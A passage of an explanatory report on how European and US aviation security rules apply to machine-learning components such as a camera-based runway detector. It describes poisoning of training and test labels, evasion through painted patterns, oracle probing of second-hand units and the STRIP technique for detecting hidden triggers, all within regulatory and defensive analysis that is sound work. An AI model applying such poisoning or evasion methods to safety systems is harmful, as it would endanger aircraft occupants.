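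The guidance also calls for a treatment plan with priorities and agreed deadlines. If the company misses a deadline for a risk that could make an aircraft unsafe, it has to record the delay and the reason. The head of the design organisation, or a delegate, then decides whether to accept the delay and may require temporary protections.

Part-IS doesn't require the fingerprints or any other particular measure. Two developers could therefore protect their labels very differently and both comply, if their authorities accept their risk assessments. Whether such measures would stop training-data poisoning depends on how the poisoning works.

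### Contractors and rented servers

Point 235, on contracted activities, is the strictest provision on outside firms. It covers only contractors that perform information security management tasks, such as monitoring the company's network for intruders. EASA confirmed this reading in its answers and wrote that point 205 covers all other suppliers. Under point 235, the contractor has to work under the company's oversight, its work has to comply with the regulation, and the authority must have access to the contractor on request. These requirements would be valuable for a labelling firm too, but point 235 does not cover labelling.

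The labelling firm and the cloud provider are therefore interfaces, whose risks the company must assess. EASA allows the company to deal with those risks by taking protective measures within its own organisation or by requiring the supplier by contract to take them. For example, the company might have its own staff label a random sample of images again and compare the results, or it might require the labelling firm to vet its employees and log every change they make.

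One contract term is compulsory under point 215(c). The company must require any contractor that could expose it to a safety-relevant security risk to report security events. The labelling firm, for instance, would have to tell the developer about a stolen password. A small developer may struggle to get this term from a large cloud provider that offers every customer the same contract.

Point 240(i) may go further, because it requires the company to appropriately establish the identity and trustworthiness of "the personnel who have access" to systems and data covered by the regulation. The text does not limit this to the company's own employees, so an authority could apply it to outside labellers who log in to the developer's image store. That would rule out anonymous online workers. The authority could also read it as applying only to staff, since the rest of point 240 concerns the company's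 own organisation.

| Asset | How Part-IS applies |
|---|---|
| Images and labels the developer stores | Directly, through point 205(a) |
| Developer's cloud account, settings and access keys | Directly, as systems it uses and services it receives |
| Parameter file before delivery | Directly |
| Labelling firm's computers and staff | Through the contract; otherwise the developer can only check the labels it receives |
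| Cloud provider's buildings, hardware and staff | Through the contract |
| Public data set or borrowed network | Directly to the developer's copy; its publisher usually has no contract with the developer |
| Detector installed in an airliner | Through the airline's own duties under Regulation 2023/203, alongside the product rules |

The developer has the least assurance about the public data set, because it can't require the publisher to report a break-in and may never learn about one. The developer can only examine its own copy of the data or decide not to use it.

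### Detecting and reporting an incident

Point 220 requires measures that detect deviations from "predetermined functional performance baselines" and set off warnings. For an ordinary server, a baseline might be the usual volume of network traffic. For model development, the company could also track how often reviewers reject labels, how many files change each week and how accurately each new version of the model locates runways in a fixed set of test images. An accuracy baseline would catch damage that affects results on those images, but not a fault that appears only in conditions the images don't cover.

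When a warning is real, the company has to contain the attack and bring the affected systems to a safe state within a recovery time it has set in advance. For stored images, that might mean restoring a clean copy overnight. Recovery is harder for a network already in use on aircraft, because the company would have to find the altered data, retrain the network, test it and get the change approved, which could take months. A realistic plan would therefore have airlines switch off the runway detector until a replacement is ready.

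Point 230 requires the company to report any incident or vulnerability that may represent a significant risk to aviation safety. The company must notify its authority as soon as it knows of the condition and send a report within 72 hours, unless exceptional circumstances prevent it. A follow-up report describes how the company is recovering and how it will prevent a repeat. If the problem affects an aircraft, the company must send the same information to the holder of the design approval, which in this example is the aircraft manufacturer.

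Suppose the developer discovers on a Monday morning that an intruder had access to its labels last spring, before it trained the current network. It has to report what it knows by Thursday morning, although its engineers may need weeks to determine whether the detector is unsafe. Reporting early seems sensible. At a joint meeting of the RTCA and EUROCAE security committees in June 2025, a participant from GE Aerospace suggested that organisations could over-report to the authorities, as long as they could withdraw a report if further analysis put the incident below the reporting threshold (minutes in RTCA, 2025).

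Vulnerabilities are reportable even if nobody has exploited them, but the definition fits learned components poorly. A vulnerability is a flaw or weakness that someone could exploit, resulting in a breach of the "information security policy", which each organisation writes itself. If researchers show that a painted pattern can mislead the runway detector, the network has a weakness. But using the pattern doesn't involve entering a system or changing a file, so it would not breach a policy concerned only with access and files. A developer that wants its staff to report such findings would do well to mention them in its policy.

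### Records and changes

Point 245 requires a company to keep records, including its contracts for information security management, the risks it identified and the measures it took, and its reports of incidents and vulnerabilities. The company must generally keep these for at least five years. It must keep records of events that may need reassessment until someone has reassessed them.

Point 245 does not list training data, labels or old versions of a model, so a developer could delete the images used to train a certified network and still comply. That would make it difficult to investigate an attack on the training data, which might be discovered only after years of flying because airliners stay in service for decades. A company could close this gap by treating the loss of its data history as a risk under point 205 and keeping the data for as long as the detector flies.

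Point 255, on managing changes, covers only changes to the ISMS. The company may handle routine changes through a procedure its authority has approved, but must get approval for any other change before making it. Reassigning responsibility for information security would be such a change, but training a new version of the runway detector would not. Training a new version could still trigger a new risk assessment under point 205(d), and the product rules govern approval of that version.

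### A learned tool in air traffic control

An air navigation provider has nearly the same duties under Regulation 2023/203. Suppose a company supplies radar data to a control centre and uses a learned component to remove false echoes, such as those from flocks of birds. An attacker might try to make the component remove the echo of a real aircraft. The company's risk assessment would need to include the recorded radar data used for training, the computers that run the component and the link to the control centre.

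Point IS.I.OR.205(e) divides the analysis between two organisations. Providers of supporting services, such as this radar company, analyse the effect on their own service rather than on aviation safety. They make the result available to the air traffic service provider, which judges the consequences for aircraft. For example, the radar company might conclude that an attack could remove one aircraft from the radar picture for 40 seconds. The control centre would then have to decide whether its controllers would notice.

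This division makes sense for equipment whose faults are easy to describe. With a learned component, the radar company knows how the model behaves but not which aircraft matter most at a given moment, while the control centre has the opposite problem. If the radar company's description omits an odd failure, such as deleting only slow aircraft near the coast, the control centre cannot assess it.

If the radar company bought the component, point 230 requires the company to report significant vulnerabilities to the organisation that designed the component. The regulation also covers approved designers and producers of air navigation equipment, but *Part-IS is now fully applicable* (Papageorgiou, February 2026) lists them as covered only once a separate regulation for their sector applies.

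Programmers need guidance on building secure tools that company-level risk management does not provide. In February 2024 the Aerospace Industries Association pointed out that ground software had no counterpart to the airborne security standards. Developers of air traffic management software follow DO-278A/ED-109A, the ground equivalent of DO-178C, for safety, but the association knew of no matching standard for security. It added that the standards then being prepared to support Part-IS would not cover the development of individual applications.

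One candidate for that role is EUROCAE's ED-205A, a process standard for the security of air traffic ground systems. It would address the association's complaint only if it guides the development of individual applications, as DO-356A does for airborne software and hardware. According to RTCA, the next task of the committee's Part-IS subgroup in June 2025 was instead a standard for the ISMS of aviation organisations.

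The Aerospace Industries Association also noted that some machine-learning tools used on the ground will take over work that licensed people do now. Regulators rely on training and examinations for that work, which involves no certified software. No standard described how to get such a tool approved.

### A secure organisation and a secure product

Part-IS applies to organisations, while CS 25.1319 applies to aeroplanes. A developer could protect its images, labels and servers perfectly and still deliver a neural network that gives wrong outputs when a certain pattern appears on the ground. It could also deliver a sound network and then lose control of its servers before the next update.

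The two sets of rules overlap once an aircraft is in service. EASA treats a certified aircraft as an important element of an airline's risk assessment. The airline already follows the manufacturer's security procedures, such as those for loading software, and has to add its Part-IS duties to them. The manufacturer's security case, in turn, relies on assumptions about how airlines operate. According to RTCA, Boeing told the June 2025 meeting that many assumptions made about operators during product development had not been validated, and that it was working to correct this.

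At the same meeting, members disagreed about how much credit an organisation should get for using certified products. This was the subject of the ninth principle in a report on ISMSs that they were finishing. Austro Control, Austria's air navigation provider, stressed that compliance with Part-IS does not guarantee product security, though certified products could help, depending on what their certification had examined. EASA's representative wanted the report to recognise certified products within the scope of Part-IS. A Rolls-Royce participant considered the subject immature and warned against counting the same risk assessment twice. After trying new wording, the group deleted the principle.

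The runway detector illustrates the danger of double counting. The aircraft manufacturer might assume that the developer's ISMS had protected the training data. The developer might leave some attacks out of its own assessment because the aircraft's certification would examine the finished detector. Each could point to an approval even though neither had checked the data. The deleted principle might have helped to settle who should check it.

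The split also leaves Europe and the United States with different systems. The FAA's representative said at the meeting that his agency would probably produce its own version of Part-IS to bridge them.

### Compliance so far

Regulators assess an ISMS on a four-level scale: present, suitable, operational and effective. They expected an organisation to have reached only the first two levels by the date its regulation applied. EASA describes this as having defined its scope, roles, security policy, risk management process and incident-handling procedures. An organisation at that stage has a method for protecting its training data, but may not yet have much experience of using that method.

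EASA allows organisations it oversees directly 18 months to progress to a fully operational system. These include approved design organisations such as the runway detector's developer. *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity*, by the law firm Jones Day, describes the 18 months as available to organisations in general, but in its answer EASA does not promise that to firms under national authorities. If counted from the date the regulation applied, the period for design organisations would end in April 2027.

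Where possible, inspectors check progress during audits they had already planned. They were also advised to be lenient in the first four months, because the requirements for the authorities' own information security did not apply until February 2026. According to Jones Day, the possible penalties for non-compliance are corrective action plans, loss of an approval and fines of up to 4% of annual income or turnover.

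There is little public evidence of how well organisations are complying with Part-IS. Papageorgiou noted the start of full application but gave no compliance figures. An EASA workshop programme lists Lufthansa Cargo and the Italian equipment manufacturer Secondo Mona for a session on early implementers' experience, and Ryanair for one on scaling the requirements to an organisation's complexity. Its session descriptions do not mention machine learning.

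## FAA special conditions and the proposed cybersecurity rule

In August 2024, the FAA proposed replacing most of its security special conditions with a general rule like CS 25.1319. The proposal does not mention machine learning, and the agency had apparently not adopted the rule by early December 2026.

### Special conditions, one design at a time

In security special conditions, the novel feature has been a connection to other networks. The FAA's *Special Conditions* for the Boeing 787-8, issued in 2007, covered computer systems that might be open to airline wireless networks, satellite links and the internet. From 2013 through 2022, the FAA issued 68 special conditions for cybersecurity.

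For its modified Boeing 757-200s, Honeywell applied in March 2025 for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing design. The new architecture would link the aeroplane to airline networks, wireless devices, satellite communications and pilots' tablets. In the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2026), published on 1 June, the agency warned that unauthorized people might reach systems needed to operate and maintain the aeroplane safely. Honeywell must:

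- protect the aeroplane's electronic systems from access by unauthorized outside sources, including access that maintenance work makes possible
- identify and assess security threats, and protect the aeroplane from all adverse impacts on safety, functionality and continued airworthiness
- establish procedures that let the operator keep the aeroplane airworthy, including after later modifications that may affect the security safeguards

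The FAA made these conditions effective the day it published them, without asking for comments first. It had published essentially the same conditions several times before and received no substantive comments. The conditions apply only to Honeywell, so another company connecting a 757 the same way would need its own set. A companion type of special condition covers unauthorized access from inside the aircraft, as in the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2024) for three Textron business jet models.

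The three conditions do not specify how to comply. Honeywell and the FAA settle that in issue papers, which record the agency's position on technical questions and the means of compliance it will accept. Early applicants wrote their certification plans to match the issue papers. After RTCA published DO-326, DO-355 and DO-356, companies wanted to use those standards instead.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the rest of the process in *Aviation Cybersecurity* (July 2026). The applicant gives the FAA a risk assessment for the special condition, and FAA engineers review the aircraft's architecture. The applicant then tests the protections on a prototype with all its systems installed. The FAA approves the test plans and reviews the results.

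New connections prompt these special conditions, so adding a learned component might not be enough to trigger them. Suppose a company adds the runway detector to an older airliner. If the detector receives updates over the airline's wireless network, the FAA would probably issue conditions like Honeywell's. If mechanics load it in a workshop and its only other input is from the camera, the company could argue that it has not opened the aircraft to any outside network. The FAA could still treat the neural network as a novel feature and write a special condition for it, but Honeywell's conditions would be a poor model because they focus on access.

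### The airline's network security program

Some special conditions require the manufacturer to give airlines security instructions. An airline that flies an aircraft covered by these conditions needs an aircraft network security program, which the FAA authorises through operations specification D301. The airline must notify its FAA office at least 90 days before the aircraft arrives. The FAA's *Operational Authorization of Aircraft Network Security Program* (2023), an advisory circular, describes one acceptable way to obtain the authorisation. Airlines may follow the current edition of DO-355 instead.

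The airline's security program must keep out unauthorized devices and people, and prevent malicious or accidental changes to the aircraft's software. The airline must also assess threats specific to its own fleets, routes and maintenance practices. A data security manager runs the program. Its manual should cover laptops and loading devices, the private keys for signing software, and parts borrowed from other airlines. The FAA also wants airlines to ban the use of personal storage devices to move aircraft data, and to hold contract mechanics to the same standards as employees.

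For the runway detector, the program would protect the parameter file once the airline receives it. Mechanics would load the file with approved equipment, and scheduled checks would confirm that the aircraft still carried the approved version. These checks could reveal model tampering but would not reveal a fault already in the approved file.

Airlines also have to analyse security logs for anomalies. The manufacturer decides which logs matter for airworthiness, so an airline may have no record of the detector's outputs unless the manufacturer included one. A log of network connections could show an intrusion, but it would look normal if the detector misread a scene when no intrusion had occurred.

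The FAA advises against independent testing that tampers with a certified system, because the tampering could make the aircraft unairworthy. An airline that wanted to test the detector's software for weaknesses would therefore have to ask the manufacturer.

An airline should have a procedure for sending relevant events to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency if it suspects an attack, rather than relying on the Service Difficulty Reports it uses for ordinary technical faults. The FAA considers those reports too slow for security events because airlines have 96 hours to file them.

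### What the 2024 proposal would require

The proposed rule would add section 25.1319, which shares its number with its European counterpart, to the FAA's standards for transport category aeroplanes. Flying's *FAA Proposes New Cybersecurity Standards for Aircraft* describes these aeroplanes as having more than 19 passenger seats or a maximum take-off weight above 19,000 pounds. The rule would also add similar provisions for engine controls, in 33.28(n), and propeller controls, in 35.23(f).

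The new section resembles the June 2026 special conditions, but it covers a wider range of attacks:

| | Special conditions for the 757-200 | Proposed 25.1319 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Access by unauthorized sources outside the aeroplane | All intentional unauthorized electronic interactions that may harm its safety |
| Assessment | Identify and assess security threats | Identify and assess security risks, considering systems separately and in relation to each other |
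| Protection | Effective protection from all adverse impacts | Mitigation "as necessary for safety, functionality, and continued airworthiness" |
| Instructions | Procedures for the operator, covering later modifications | All procedures and instructions needed to maintain the protections |

Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026) also found the June conditions less extensive than the proposal. It attributed this partly to the FAA's practice of putting technical detail in its means-of-compliance documents.

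The first row of the table matters most for learned components. A special condition about "access" directs the applicant's attention to network connections. The proposed rule gives the applicant more to consider because an IUEI can also involve unauthorized use, denial or modification of information. The rule would also apply whether or not the aeroplane had a novel network connection.

In the explanation published with the proposal, the FAA said it expects the applicant to begin the assessment by identifying every threat condition associated with the system, its architecture and its interfaces. The applicant would then assess how severe each effect could be and how likely someone is to exploit the vulnerabilities. It could reduce the risk with one or more layers of technical protection, or with controls on its processes. The FAA would decide whether the applicant had done enough.

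The required instructions would cover more than ordinary maintenance. The airline would have to follow the manufacturer's security procedures and would use them to develop its network security program. For engines and propellers, the instructions would have to cover the transfer of control software, monitoring software and data between the aircraft, the engine or propeller, and ground systems.

The proposed engine provision, 33.28(n), could affect machine-learning models that predict wear from sensor readings. The FAA warned that an attack could corrupt the health data that airlines use for maintenance decisions. The provision would cover a model running on the engine's monitoring computer. If the model ran on a ground server instead, the required instructions would protect data sent to it, but the proposal contains no requirements for the server itself.

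The FAA did not expect the rule to change much for manufacturers, because the rule would apply the same substantive requirements as current special conditions through the same methods. The agency estimated that processing a special condition takes about 170 hours of staff time and costs $13,498. Eliminating these special conditions would save the agency only about $92,000 a year. It did not estimate savings for applicants because it lacked the data.

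Consistency is a stronger argument for the rule. The FAA found that repeated special conditions could produce criteria that differed between projects and from other countries' rules. A manufacturer seeking approval in both the United States and Europe has to meet both sets of requirements. The FAA expected its rule to give these manufacturers a single set, although the rule's wording differs slightly from EASA's.

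### The delayed final rule

The comment period closed on 21 October 2024. According to minutes of the RTCA and EUROCAE committee, the target for the final rule moved from January 2026 to March, and then to late in the first quarter. The quarter ended without a rule, and on 1 June the FAA was still issuing special conditions.

The lack of a submission to the White House budget office by then is weak evidence of how far the work had progressed, because the FAA had classed the proposal as not a "significant regulatory action" and the office ordinarily reviews only rules in that category. In July 2026, GAO still described the rule as proposed and considered how it would work "if finalized in its current state".

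A separate June 2026 proposal would turn other frequently used special conditions into general rules for large aeroplanes. It covers topics such as cabin layouts, lavatory fire protection, oxygen outlets and thrust reversers, according to *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* (Ryan, 2026). It does not appear to replace the cybersecurity proposal.

The FAA also published a draft advisory circular, now known as AC 20-200, with the 2024 proposal. It would describe one acceptable way to comply and refer applicants to the guidance they already use for special conditions. The agency does not appear to have issued a final version. A final version issued soon would probably have to rely on the methods standard DO-356A, since DO-356B has not yet been published.

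### What the FAA has said about machine learning

The proposed rule applies to all of an aeroplane's "equipment, systems, and networks", so it would cover a runway detector as well as a conventional flight computer. But it does not define adequate protection for a neural network. An applicant would have to work that out from standards written for conventional software, or propose its own method to the FAA.

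The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, addresses machine learning and distinguishes learned AI, such as the frozen runway detector, from learning AI, which keeps changing in operation. The roadmap sets out principles and plans for future work, so a manufacturer can't use it as a means of compliance with a security requirement.

Special conditions could remain important for learned components even after the FAA adopts a general rule. The agency acknowledged in its proposal that it might still occasionally need cybersecurity special conditions. A plausible case is a neural network with a vulnerability that the general rule did not adequately address. A special condition could set requirements for one model's training data or require tests of its resistance to adversarial inputs, without the FAA first having to set an industry-wide standard. However,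 different manufacturers could again face different criteria.

### GAO's review of certification

GAO concluded in July 2026 that the FAA's certification process matches the key practices for reducing cybersecurity risk. It identified seven such practices:

1. Define the system's characteristics and purpose.
2. Decide how much security it needs, based on risks and threats.
3. Identify suitable security measures.
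4. Implement them.
5. Assess how well they work.
6. Document the work and decide whether to approve the system, accepting any remaining risk.
7. Monitor the measures and reassess security when the system changes.

GAO's conclusion covers the current special conditions and the proposed rule together. It is less reassuring than it sounds, because GAO drew the seven practices partly from industry standards, including RTCA's, and the FAA accepts RTCA's standards as a means of compliance. A process built on those standards could be expected to match the practices. The practices are also very general; the fifth, for example, requires an assessment of whether security measures work, but does not require a method suitable for a neural network.

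For this part of its review, GAO compared FAA strategies, regulations and procedures with the list of practices. It did not test whether an attacker could break into a certified aircraft. GAO did examine security records for eight systems, but these systems were the FAA's own, such as the Juneau Airport Wind System and an aeronautical communications system. The review therefore supports the claim that the FAA's documented general process is sound, but it provides little evidence about how well that process works on a particular aircraft, with or without a learned component.

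GAO noted that no successful cyberattacks on avionics had been reported. A second GAO report, *Aviation Cybersecurity* (September 2026), was more critical of the FAA's work on radio communications. Attackers could intercept the text messages that pilots and controllers exchange, or spoof them by sending false messages that appear genuine, such as a cancellation of a flight's clearance. The FAA had identified spoofing and jamming as threats but had not completed its assessments of the risks and possible protections. A learned component that used these messages as inputs would also be vulnerable to spoofing, even if its own files were secure.

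### The cybersecurity rulemaking committee

In the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, Congress directed the FAA to convene an aviation rulemaking committee on civil aircraft cybersecurity. Such committees advise the FAA but don't make rules. According to GAO, this one is to review cybersecurity standards and recommend changes for aircraft, aeronautical products, ground support systems, airports and air traffic control systems. European law covers aircraft and ground systems partly through CS 25.1319 and partly through Part-IS.

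The committee's recommendations are due in December 2026. One of its groups deals with emerging technology, so the committee could address learned components, for instance by recommending that the FAA clarify how the definition of an IUEI applies to them.

Any such recommendation could take years to become a rule. The FAA took eight years to turn the previous working group's recommendations into the current proposal. Guidance could come sooner, because the agency can revise an advisory circular without changing a regulation.

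The 2024 act also requires the FAA to set up a process and timeline for regularly screening aircraft software and equipment for signs of compromise. The August 2024 proposal contains no such timetable. For a machine-learning component, the simplest screening would be to compare its parameters with the approved parameter file, which airlines can already do during scheduled checks. This comparison would not detect training-data poisoning.

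### Small aircraft and drones

The 2024 proposal leaves out small aeroplanes and helicopters. The FAA considers its existing rules sufficient for them, whereas EASA has specific security provisions for both.

| Type of aircraft or part | Current FAA approach | Proposed security provision |
|---|---|---|
| Large aeroplanes | Special conditions | 25.1319 |
| Engines and propellers | Existing rules, with an issue paper on compliance | 33.28(n) and 35.23(f) |
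| Small aeroplanes | General rules, including 23.2500, 23.2505 and 23.2510 | None in the 2024 proposal |
| Helicopters | General rules 27.1301 and 27.1309, or 29.1301 and 29.1309 | None in the 2024 proposal |

The FAA's reasoning is hard to reconcile with its position on airliners. It found general rules 25.1301 and 25.1309 inadequate for the vulnerabilities of connected aeroplanes, yet it considers the correspondingly numbered helicopter rules sufficient. It pointed out that the working group had mainly recommended policy changes rather than regulatory ones for small aeroplanes and helicopters. That explains why the FAA chose policy over regulation, but not why a general rule would protect a connected helicopter better than a connected airliner.

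Small-aircraft manufacturers can use a dedicated security standard, ASTM F3532 (*Standard Practice for Protection of Aircraft Systems from Intentional Unauthorized Electronic Interactions*). It gives methods for meeting ASTM's general requirements for small-aircraft systems. The 2023 edition lists ED-202A, ED-203A and AMC 20-42 among its references, so it draws on the same guidance as the airliner rules.

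Manufacturers have to use F3532 for threat conditions that can cause hazardous or catastrophic failures, including through connected systems. ED-203A has a lower threshold, which Lomas gives as major severity. Suppose a small aeroplane has a runway detector that only advises the pilot, and its worst credible effect is major. F3532 would not require the manufacturer to analyse attacks on it, but an airliner manufacturer would have to analyse attacks on a detector with the same worst effect.

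This difference matters because learned components may reach small aircraft and drones before airliners, so early ones could enter service without the kind of attack analysis an airliner would need.

The FAA has proposed an explicit security requirement for drones, so a small drone could face a more explicit security rule than a helicopter carrying passengers. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Hacker No Fly Zone*, proposed section 108.875 would require manufacturers to protect a drone's equipment, systems and networks from IUEIs as part of a process called airworthiness acceptance. The proposed drone rules also include cybersecurity duties for operators and for companies that provide services to them, such as notifying the FAA of incidents.

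These design rules do not automatically cover every aircraft already in service. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition in an existing fleet, it can issue an airworthiness directive, which owners must follow. National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the FAA adopted a directive requiring locking features on network interfaces in certain Bombardier aeroplanes to prevent unauthorized access. Canada's regulator had ordered a correction in January 2025. A lock is a simple remedy for an exposed port, but if the unsafe condition were a weakness in a neural network, the FAA might have to order airlines to switch the component off while its developer trained and tested a replacement.

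## Three views on whether the existing rules are enough

CS 25.1319 and Part-IS make no exception for learned components, so people disagree mainly about methods. The question is whether a company that follows the existing standards will have dealt with attacks on training data and camera images as well as attacks on files and networks. One view is that it will, because the standards don't depend on any particular technology. EASA wants to keep the process but add AI-specific objectives. The Aerospace Industries Association considers the current standards insufficient and wants the first certification standard for machine learning to include security.

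### The model as one more asset

The case for leaving the rules alone begins with the wording of CS 25.1319, which applies to equipment, systems and networks without naming any particular technology. Analysts start from what an attack could do to the aircraft. A wrong position sent to the autopilot is equally dangerous whether the attacker changed a file, moved some labels in the training data or painted a pattern beside the runway.

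A good design can also make the network's weaknesses matter less. Suppose a conventional monitor compares the sideways position given by the runway detector with that given by a satellite navigation receiver, and warns the crew when the two differ by more than 8 metres. If the receiver is right, an attacker who fools only the detector can shift the aircraft by at most 8 metres without triggering a warning, which is too little to take it off a 45-metre-wide runway. A larger error triggers the warning, and the crew abandons the approach. To take the aircraft off the runway, the attacker would also have to defeat the receiver or the monitor, and the existing methods work for equipment of that kind.

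General rules may also stay useful for longer than lists of attacks. A rule that listed the attacks known in 2020 would not cover later ones, whereas Part-IS requires an organisation to revise its risk assessment whenever its knowledge of the risks changes.

No organisation appears to have argued publicly that the current security methods suffice for learned components, so this position is best treated as a reading of the rule texts. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, comes close. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on EASA's AI proposals, the association wants AI "regulated and certified to the same standards as any other system". But it was discussing safety in general, and it also considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical work. It argues that AI should not get easier treatment, which doesn't mean that today's methods can assess it.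 EASA supports the position in part, since it considers CS 25.1319 still valid for AI-based systems, provided that new standards and means of compliance fill the gaps.

A weakness of the monitor example is that it needs an independent source of position. A camera system is most useful where other landing aids are missing or unreliable, and there the monitor would have little to check the camera's position estimate against. An attacker might also jam the satellite signal, and the FAA's definition of an IUEI excludes jamming. Without an independent position, safety depends on how hard it is to fool the network. The existing process requires the applicant to rate that difficulty, but its rating methods assume protections that behave as specified.

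### EASA's objectives for AI

EASA would keep AMC 20-42 and adapt it to machine learning. It described how in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. EASA said in the paper that the security of machine learning was still under study and that no commonly recognised protection had proved effective in all cases. It warned that a learned component's initial protection may degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology. Designers should therefore make the system fail safely even under an attack they did not foresee.

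The concept paper is guidance, not a rule. For the first projects, EASA expected to turn it into special conditions and certification review items, documents that settle technical questions for one project. By the time of its May 2023 AI roadmap, EASA was already applying its earlier concept papers to certification projects through special conditions.

The second issue contains three security objectives:

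1. IS-01: for each AI-based system and its data sets, identify the information security risks that affect safety, including threats specific to AI.
2. IS-02: document how to mitigate the AI-specific risks.
3. IS-03: validate and verify that the chosen security controls reduce those risks to an acceptable level.

These objectives largely repeat the loop in AMC 20-42. The most important addition is the reference to data sets in IS-01, which brings the runway images and labels into the aircraft's security case. Without it, a manufacturer that lists only what is installed on the aircraft could leave this data out of its security scope, since the data stays on the developer's servers.

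EASA took its threat list largely from a 2021 report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Some of the threats appear in the suggested means of meeting IS-01. Others appear under ORG-02, a provision that organisations should continuously assess security risks during design, production and operation.

| Threat | What the attacker does | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Finds small changes to an input that cause large changes in the output | IS-01 |
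| Poisoning | Alters data to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction | IS-01 and ORG-02 |
| Oracle | Feeds a model chosen inputs and studies the outputs, often to prepare another attack | IS-01 |
| Denial of service | Supplies badly formatted data, or inputs designed to take a long time to process | ORG-02 |

The oracle threat matters for equipment that airlines sell second-hand. Someone could buy a used runway detector and study it for months without going near an aircraft in service. Denial of service is probably a smaller concern for this detector, because a network that performs the same operations on every image takes about the same time on each one.

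Under ORG-02, poisoning includes unauthorized changes to the validation and test data, not just the training data. This is useful because an attacker who mislabels the same kind of image in both the training and test sets could make a faulty detector look accurate.

To meet IS-02, an applicant would choose controls from ENISA's report. EASA notes that some of these match its objectives for learning assurance, the planned evidence that a developer trained, tested and implemented a model correctly. Several objectives elsewhere in the concept paper would also close gaps in the current security rules:

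- A developer that reuses a trained network must assess the impact first. Part-IS covers the developer's copy of such a network but can't bind its publisher.
- Configuration management must cover archiving and retention of a model's life-cycle data. Part-IS does not require a company to keep its training images.
- The system must record the operational data needed to explain its behaviour after a flight. An airline's current security logs may not include the detector's outputs at all.
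- Suppliers, users and other outsiders need a way to report vulnerabilities. This would give researchers who found a misleading pattern somewhere to send their results.

IS-03 is the hardest to meet because it requires evidence that the controls work. For poisoning, EASA suggests a technique called STRIP. Testers blend an image with several others and check whether the network's output stays unusually constant, which may happen when a hidden trigger in the image controls the output. Researchers designed STRIP for networks that sort images into categories, but the runway detector outputs coordinates, so its developer would have to adapt the technique or find another. For evasion, EASA refers applicants to its learning assurance guidance on robustness in adverse conditions.

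### How the objectives scale with risk

EASA adjusts its objectives according to two factors. One is the assurance level of the item that contains the model. The other is the AI level, which describes the division of work between the system and people:

| AI level | Role of the system |
|---|---|
| 1 | Assists a person |
| 2 | Makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with limited or no human intervention in real time |

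A runway detector would be at level 1 if it only displayed a position to the pilots, and at level 2 if it steered the autopilot while they supervised.

In areas that use security assurance levels (SALs), such as aircraft certification, the SAL also determines how strictly each security objective applies. The applicant must satisfy the objective with independence, satisfy it without independence, or negotiate with the authority about whether and how to satisfy it. Independence generally means that someone other than the developer checks the work.

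This works well for IS-02 and IS-03, which concern protections, but less well for IS-01. An applicant assigns a SAL to a security measure only after identifying the risks the measure must counter, so it can't use the SAL to decide how thoroughly to look for those risks.

EASA will also at first accept only applications in which the learned part of the system contains no items at DAL A or B. Designers may not lower the assurance level of items inside that part, as they sometimes can when several independent items share a function. A runway detector that guides automatic landings in fog would therefore not qualify. These limits reduce the harm that an attack on an early learned component could do, but they postpone the hardest security questions.

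EASA allows extra safeguards, such as a monitor with a conventional backup system, to make up for partial coverage of its learning assurance and explainability objectives, but not for gaps in information security. The satellite navigation monitor could still count as a security control under IS-02, but the applicant would have to identify the attacks it counters and verify that it stops them. EASA's approach therefore differs from the technology-neutral view, under which an acceptable overall risk might be enough.

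On 3 June 2026 EASA released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules or knowledge. It also covers level 3 systems, where the human user is at a distance or absent. EASA (2026) announced these additions but did not mention any changes to the security objectives. Security matters more at level 3 because there may be no pilot watching the runway when the detector reports a wrong position.

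### The Aerospace Industries Association's case

The Aerospace Industries Association published its paper in February 2024, a month before EASA's second issue. It argued that a nearly defect-free implementation of a model is not enough, because the danger may lie in the data set or in the environment where the developer trains the model. Someone who tampers with either can skew the model, and programmers will then faithfully reproduce the fault in the flight software.

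The Aerospace Industries Association accepted that the existing standards largely address the risks that learned components share with other software, such as flaws in code that processes outside inputs. DO-326A, DO-356A and the related software standards might therefore help to secure an onboard machine-learning application. But the association considered them "insufficient for complete protection of the aircraft" because current guidance provided no protection against data poisoning.

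A manufacturer has to show that its product is free of vulnerabilities that affect safety. The association concluded that if no accepted guidance explains how to show this for a learned component, the manufacturer may be unable to demonstrate compliance, in which case the authority can't grant approval. On this account, the gap in guidance would delay new products more than it would let unsafe ones into service. That holds only if the authority recognises that evidence is missing, and a reviewer who accepts a signed parameter file as secure might never ask about the training labels.

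The association therefore asked the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee on machine learning to include protections in the first issue of its certification standard. It wanted the guidance to cover models on the ground and aboard aircraft, and the training environment. It also wanted graded levels of assurance for the parts of the work unique to AI, so that a developer would protect its training data more rigorously for a more dangerous function.

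The paper's working group knows the existing standards well. Two of its three members, Stefan Schwindt of GE Aerospace and Anup Raje of Honeywell, also attend the RTCA and EUROCAE committee that maintains them. They aren't disinterested, since their employers would benefit from a predictable route to approval. But manufacturers rarely ask for extra requirements without a reason, and these asked because they did not know how to comply.

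The association's claim that current guidance offers no protection against data poisoning needs some qualification in Europe. It is most convincing for the product standards, whose measures protect equipment and files. But EASA gives data poisoning during development as an example of a risk that organisations will have to manage under Part-IS, which was already law in early 2024 though it did not yet apply. The claim still applies to companies outside Part-IS and to the United States, which has no equivalent rule. Even companies within Part-IS get no technical instructions for preventing or detecting poisoned data.

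EASA and the association mostly agree. Both would keep the existing protections and add AI-specific ones in proportion to risk. They differ over how urgently industry needs a common standard. EASA can settle the details of early projects case by case, while the association wants manufacturers to know, before they apply, what evidence an authority will accept.

### What the standards committee has done

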